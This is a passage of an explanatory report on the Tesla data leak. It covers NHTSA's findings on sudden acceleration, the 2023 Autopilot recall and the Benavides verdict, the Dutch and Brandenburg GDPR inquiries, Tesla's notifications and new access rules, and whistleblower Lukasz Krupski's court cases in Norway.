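NHTSA's findings make pedal misapplication the most likely explanation for leaked complaints about cars that shot forward in car parks or driveways, but they are much weaker evidence about acceleration with Autopilot on. In the 2021 review, the agency excluded a car that had moved unexpectedly at a red light with adaptive cruise control on, because it did not count this as the kind of acceleration alleged in the petition. In the review that ended in December 2026, all 23 incidents it analysed had happened in manual driving, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请*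 (2026). The 2021 result also cannot simply be applied to all 2,400 leaked complaints, because most of Sparks's cases were crashes, while the leaked table may include many cases in which a car sped up without hitting anything.

### When the data contradict the driver

One of the crashes in the 2021 review shows how a car's data can contradict its driver. In May 2019 a woman turned into her driveway in a Model 3 and hit the stone wall of her house. She said the car had stopped and was waiting for the garage door to open when it accelerated. But in video from the car's front camera, the car never stops and the garage doors stay closed. The log recorded the accelerator going from 0 to 88 per cent in about a second, then a press of the brake less than half a second before impact. The driver was not necessarily lying, since someone who believes her foot is on the brake will think the car has accelerated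 by itself.

The same crash also exposed errors in Tesla's data. The car's event data recorder, a separate device that stores the last seconds before a crash, did not record the late braking. Tesla's software for producing reports from the Model 3's recorder had also reversed the sign of the acceleration, so a car that was speeding up appeared to be slowing down. In 2020, Belt based a theory of brake failure partly on the reversed figures. NHTSA noticed the mistake in the reports on this and several other Model 3 crashes because the acceleration figures contradicted the recorded speeds. Tesla confirmed the error and corrected the software.

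The relatives of David and Sheila Brown have raised similar questions about a crash in Saratoga, California. Handelsblatt learned the details of this case from the investigation records, not from the leak. The couple died after their Model 3 went through a red light at 183 km/h on 12 August 2020 and hit a Toyota pickup.

About eight minutes earlier, David Brown had pulled onto the hard shoulder of a highway, taken off his seat belt and spent more than four minutes using the car's computer, where he opened the Autopilot settings. After he drove on, the collision warning system briefly slowed the car and Autopilot switched off, according to the data. The accelerator reading was 95 per cent when the Tesla clipped another car and 100 per cent at the final impact. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board ruled out drugs and health problems and concluded that Brown must have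 confused the pedals. Tesla argues that Autopilot was irrelevant because it was off.

The Browns' daughters sued Tesla anyway. They want to know why their father opened the Autopilot settings, and why the data show a brief attempt to brake although the accelerator was apparently pressed to the floor. Their doubts are understandable, because almost all the crashes in NHTSA's 2021 review happened within three seconds of the sudden acceleration, whereas Brown's car hit one vehicle, left the highway and kept going to the junction. But neither the braking nor his opening the settings shows that the accelerator reading was false.

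Families in such cases depend heavily on Tesla, which built the recording systems and often holds the most detailed logs. An independent expert needs access to the data to check whether they are consistent with video, damage to the car and other recordings.

### The 2023 recall and the Benavides verdict

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. No public document seems to connect the recall with Krupski's material, though campaigners list it among the events that followed the leak. It grew out of an NHTSA investigation that began in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. Krupski and Greenspan did not report to the agency until that November. The recall also dealt with a different problem from most of the leaked complaints. Tesla updated the software to do more to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot was steering,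 not to fix phantom braking or unintended acceleration.

The phantom-braking investigation is closer to the leak in subject and timing. It opened about three months after Krupski's report, but NHTSA said it was responding to a rise in owners' complaints. Krupski says the agency interviewed him several times, which suggests it took some interest in his information, but it has not said publicly what it did with the material.

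The largest verdict against Tesla over Autopilot also rested on other evidence. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered the company to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a Model S with Autopilot on killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. Tesla said it would appeal.

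## The Dutch data-protection inquiry and Tesla's actions after publication

The 2023 recall and the Florida verdict concerned Tesla's cars. Regardless of whether any car was defective, data-protection authorities had to deal with the leaked files and the question of why a service technician could open the personal records of tens of thousands of colleagues.

### The rules on access and notification

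Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), only employees who need personal data for their work may see it, as Bender and colleagues explain. Tesla had a similar rule that let staff share passport and social security numbers only with colleagues who demonstrably needed them, and only with password protection and a manager's permission.

If personal data reach someone who should not have them, the company must notify the responsible authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The data-protection commissioner of the German state of Brandenburg (LDA) explains this duty in her annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024*. A company need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also inform the people affected. A company that is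 still investigating can send a preliminary notice and complete it later.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was responsible for the case because Tesla's European headquarters is in Amsterdam. When a case crosses borders, the authority in the country of the company's main European base takes the lead. Authorities in other countries can take part if the case considerably affects people there.

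Fines for breaching the GDPR's basic principles, which include keeping data confidential, can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Tesla's revenue in 2022 was about $81.5 billion, which gives Handelsblatt's figure of $3.26 billion. The Reuters report *Dutch Watchdog Probes Alleged Tesla Data Breach* (Alkousaa, 2023) gave the figure as €3.26 billion, but at the exchange rate of the time the maximum was about €3 billion. The ceiling for late notification alone is 2 per cent, or about $1.63 billion.

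Actual fines vary widely. In the week Handelsblatt published its first articles, Meta, Facebook's parent company, received a record €1.2 billion fine from its lead European regulator. Brandenburg's commissioner imposed five fines in all of 2024, totalling just under €33,500.

### From Brandenburg to The Hague

In spring 2023 a former Tesla employee, very probably Krupski, contacted the Brandenburg commissioner, Dagmar Hartge, because Tesla's German factory is in her state. LDA Brandenburg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* describes the case without naming the company. The man reported that an internal information system let employees open large amounts of data unrelated to their jobs. According to Bender and colleagues, he also wrote to Hartge that he was worried because people in China and Russia could access the data too.

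Shortly afterwards he sent her office about 270 megabytes of encrypted data, less than 1 per cent of what Handelsblatt had. The commissioner described three of the tables:

| Table | Records worldwide | EU | Germany | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Former employees | Nearly 200,000 | More than 9,000 | More than 2,000 | Dates of hiring and departure |
| Departures in 2020 and 2021 | About 80,000 | About 3,000 | About 1,000 | Position, job profile and usually the reason for leaving |
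| Employees | More than 68,000 | More than 5,000 | More than 1,800 | Usually home address, phone number, email address, social security number and passport or identity card number |

The reasons for leaving included poor performance, unexcused absence, a move to a competitor, overwork, long-term illness and a relative who needed care. A manager might need this information about a few people, but it is hard to see why a service technician would need it about thousands. The informant pointed out that he had never had any duties in personnel administration.

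The commissioner's staff inferred from the context that the tables were part of requests to Tesla's software developers and were meant to show them errors in the personnel system, such as duplicate entries. This would explain how personnel records got into project-management software. The 200,000 records may therefore count some people more than once, so they do not necessarily contradict Handelsblatt's figure of more than 100,000 current and former employees. The package contained no customer data, so the staff could not use it to confirm what the informant had reported about customers.

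Hartge's office decided that the case crossed borders, briefed the AP in a video conference and passed on the data. It also registered as an authority with an interest in the case, which gave it a say in the legal assessment. Her spokesman told Handelsblatt that the evidence should be taken seriously and that the case would be particularly grave if the allegations were true, partly because of the number of people affected worldwide. Hartge said she could not remember a data leak on that scale.

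The AP was much more reserved, with a spokesperson telling Reuters on 26 May 2023, "We are aware of the Handelsblatt story and we are looking into it." Citing agency policy, the spokesperson would not say whether the AP had opened an investigation or might open one. Reuters' headline, which described the watchdog as "probing" the breach, therefore went slightly further than the AP's statement. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported only that the AP might investigate. The AP confirmed to Handelsblatt that it was dealing with the case but gave no details because it did not want to disrupt the process.

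According to LDA Brandenburg's report for 2023, the Dutch authority took over the investigation and asked Tesla for a statement and answers to a series of questions. At the end of 2023, the Dutch authority was still evaluating the answers.

### When Tesla knew

Tesla said it discovered the leak in May 2023. Bender and colleagues found this surprising, because their reporters had begun contacting customers and employees in February. At least one of these people, a former team leader at the Grünheide factory, said he had then told Tesla. He complained on LinkedIn that he had heard nothing more from the company.

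If his message reached the right department, Tesla had a reason to look for a leak about three months before it told the authorities. But the 72 hours begin when a company becomes aware of a breach, and one message from a former employee may not have been enough to establish awareness. The 2018 warning from the employee in Las Vegas does not show that Tesla was aware of a breach either, since it concerned who could see data inside Tesla, not data that had left the company.

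Tesla had detailed information by 10 May, when Handelsblatt sent its questions, but it is less clear how quickly the company acted. Bender and colleagues write that Tesla, by its own account, informed European authorities "three days later". That could mean three days after the questions or three days after the letter from Tesla's lawyer, which arrived about a week before publication, because the sentence follows a description of both. Counting from the questions gives 13 May, right on the 72-hour limit, while counting from the letter gives about 22 May, well past it.

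Other accounts do not say exactly when Tesla notified the authorities. Handelsblatt reported on 26 May that Tesla had sent the AP a preliminary notice, but the AP's spokesperson told Reuters the same day that they were not aware of any representations from the company. The spokesperson may not have known about the notice. LDA Brandenburg confirms that both authorities received a formal notification after the reporters had confronted the company.

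Clearly missing the deadline does not always lead to a penalty. In a case described in Brandenburg's 2024 report, the state's police notified the commissioner of a data breach more than seven months late. She formally objected under the law that governs police data, but used her discretion not to issue a reprimand under the GDPR.

### No published decision

As of December 2026, the AP does not appear to have published a decision about the leak. It does not publish every measure it takes, so it could have closed the case without an announcement, perhaps after Tesla changed its access rules, or it could still be investigating. A fine near the maximum would almost certainly have become public, because Tesla would have had to tell its investors.

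Neither LDA Brandenburg's 2024 report nor its *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* has a chapter on the case. The 2024 report's section on European procedures discusses complaints about only one company, PayPal, although the office took part in 987 cooperation procedures that year. Brandenburg could have objected to a draft decision by the AP, so it would have known about a major penalty and would probably have mentioned it. It could easily have left out a reprimand or a quiet closure.

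The AP announced on 22 February 2023 that it had closed a separate investigation into Tesla's Sentry Mode, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Data Protection Authority investigation into Tesla regarding Sentry Mode compliance*. Sentry Mode uses a parked car's cameras to protect it against theft and vandalism. The announcement came three months before Handelsblatt's first articles, so the closure cannot have cleared Tesla over the leak.

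IAPP's *Netherlands' DPA investigation prompts changes to Tesla security cameras* reports that the AP imposed no fine in the Sentry Mode case. Tesla had changed the feature to record only when the user switched it on, and had shortened the storage time for images. The AP also concluded that the car's owner, not Tesla, was legally responsible for the images. Tesla could hardly argue the same about its own personnel files, but the case shows that the AP was willing to forgo a fine after a company had changed its practices.

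### What Tesla told investors and employees

Tesla first mentioned the leak publicly in its quarterly report to the SEC in late July 2023. It wrote that a foreign news outlet had reported obtaining misappropriated data, said to include confidential business and personal information. Tesla added that it was continuing its internal investigation and cooperating with law enforcement.

The report listed the leak alongside investigations by the SEC and the US Justice Department, and warned that an unfavourable development in any of these matters could materially harm Tesla's business, finances or brand. Companies routinely include such warnings in their filings, and this one covered the whole group of cases, so it does not show how much Tesla expected the leak to cost.

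Most of the people in the files waited longer for information. Alkousaa reported that in May the German union IG Metall called the revelations "disturbing" and urged Tesla to inform employees about all data-protection violations. Tesla began writing to those affected on 18 August, 100 days after receiving Handelsblatt's questions. The GDPR requires companies to inform individuals without undue delay when the risk to those individuals is high, but it sets no 72-hour limit for doing so. Tesla could argue that it first had to identify the people in more than 23,000 files.

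Tesla also notified the attorney general of Maine that the leak had affected a total of 75,735 people. Neither Tesla nor Handelsblatt explained why this was lower than the more than 100,000 current and former employees in the files. Tesla may have counted only people whose social security numbers or similar details had leaked. The table of employees with identity numbers that Brandenburg received has about 68,000 entries, roughly the same as Tesla's total. Handelsblatt could not find out why Tesla had waited until August to alert US authorities, or whether it had notified other states.

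In the letters, Tesla's data protection officer blamed two former employees, who had passed on the data in violation of the company's security and data-protection rules. He wrote that Tesla had found no evidence of misuse that could harm the recipients. The company offered them free membership of Experian's IdentityWorks, which monitors credit records for signs of identity theft and helps victims deal with it. The service is most useful in the United States, where a criminal with someone's social security number may be able to take out loans in their name and ruin their credit rating.

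Employees in the United States also brought class actions over the leak. Those claims are based on American law and do not depend on what the AP decides.

### The new access rules

In the internal notice that Handelsblatt obtained in September 2023, Tesla announced that it was ending automatic access to Jira at the request of its legal department. Employees would now have to apply for access. Administrators had to restrict access by default, extend it only when someone needed it, and check the settings regularly.

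Tesla also told staff never to upload sensitive personal data to Jira. Its examples included performance feedback, salaries, share awards, bank details, dates of birth, passport numbers and customers' contact details. Handelsblatt had leaked documents containing each of these. Tesla told employees to restrict access immediately to any ticket they thought was not secure enough.

Bender and colleagues read the notice as Tesla's first indirect admission that its data protection needed improvement. The new instructions closely match the GDPR's rule that only people who need personal data should see it, and Tesla would have had little reason to issue them if Jira had already worked that way. A company can, however, tighten its security after a theft without conceding that the old arrangements were unlawful. Handelsblatt could not establish whether Tesla had also restricted access to the old documents.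 If it had not, years of personal data would have remained as accessible as before, despite the ban on new uploads.

The notice also weakens Tesla's explanation that former employees had abused their access. A company is responsible for letting an employee open files unrelated to his work, even if he breaks its rules by opening them, and the data-protection authorities were concerned with the company's responsibility.

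### The Norwegian court cases

Tesla took Krupski to court in Norway after Handelsblatt approached the company for comment. According to AIWI's case study, Tesla brought two cases, one for the return of a company laptop and the collection of evidence, and the other for an injunction to stop him distributing internal data.

A Norwegian court granted an interim injunction in May 2023. It prohibited Krupski from "accessing, deleting or altering or otherwise modifying" the data, as reported in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* (2024). In Blueprint's view, this effectively prevented him from sharing the information with anyone, including regulators. He still gave interviews under his own name that November, while the injunction was in force.

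On 1 June 2023, police searched Krupski's home and seized almost all his electronic devices. A court received copies of the data. His lawyers argued that he was a whistleblower and that Tesla should not get information relevant to his disclosures.

AIWI and Blueprint both support Krupski, and neither sets out the arguments Tesla made in court. The company's letters to Handelsblatt and to its employees suggest it believed he had abused his access and broken its confidentiality and data rules. Tesla also had a legitimate reason to contain the data. The files included the identity numbers and home addresses of people who had nothing to do with the dispute, and every additional copy increased the risk to them.

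On 12 July 2024, Buskerud District Court lifted the injunction. In the passages Blueprint quotes, the court found that Krupski's actions were "legitimate whistleblowing" about "reprehensible conditions" at Tesla. It found that he had tried to raise his concerns internally without being heard, and that the company's "lack of openness and safety" had made it necessary to go outside the company. The court held that he had a legal right to inform the authorities and the media about matters of public interest, and that an injunction stopping him violated Norwegian employment law and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

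Krupski's lawyer, Kyrre Eggen, said the ruling applied even though the data belonged to the company and his client did not have permission to access them. If so, the court considered the public interest more important than Tesla's main objections. The internal warnings known from Krupski's own account were about fire risks and working conditions, whereas the files he passed on concerned data protection and the behaviour of cars. The quoted passages do not explain how the court connected the two, and they contain no finding that Tesla's cars were defective or that the company had broken the GDPR.

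Krupski won a second case in December 2024, over his treatment as an employee. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla* says he experienced demotion, ostracism and threats of violence at the company. The court ruled that Tesla had unlawfully retaliated against him and awarded him 150,000 kroner, about £10,000. It also ordered Tesla to pay nearly 2 million kroner, about £140,000, towards his legal costs.

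The damages were much lower than Krupski's lawyers had requested for his lost earnings and pension. He called the ruling a victory but said it "wasn't everything I had hoped for". He was later unemployed and raising money online for his living and legal expenses, according to AIWI.

At the end of 2025, a Norwegian appeal court confirmed that Tesla had to pay the costs of Krupski's challenge to the injunction. It also ordered the company to delete the information gathered in the June 2023 search and to pay the related legal costs. According to AIWI, other disputes between Krupski and Tesla are still under way.
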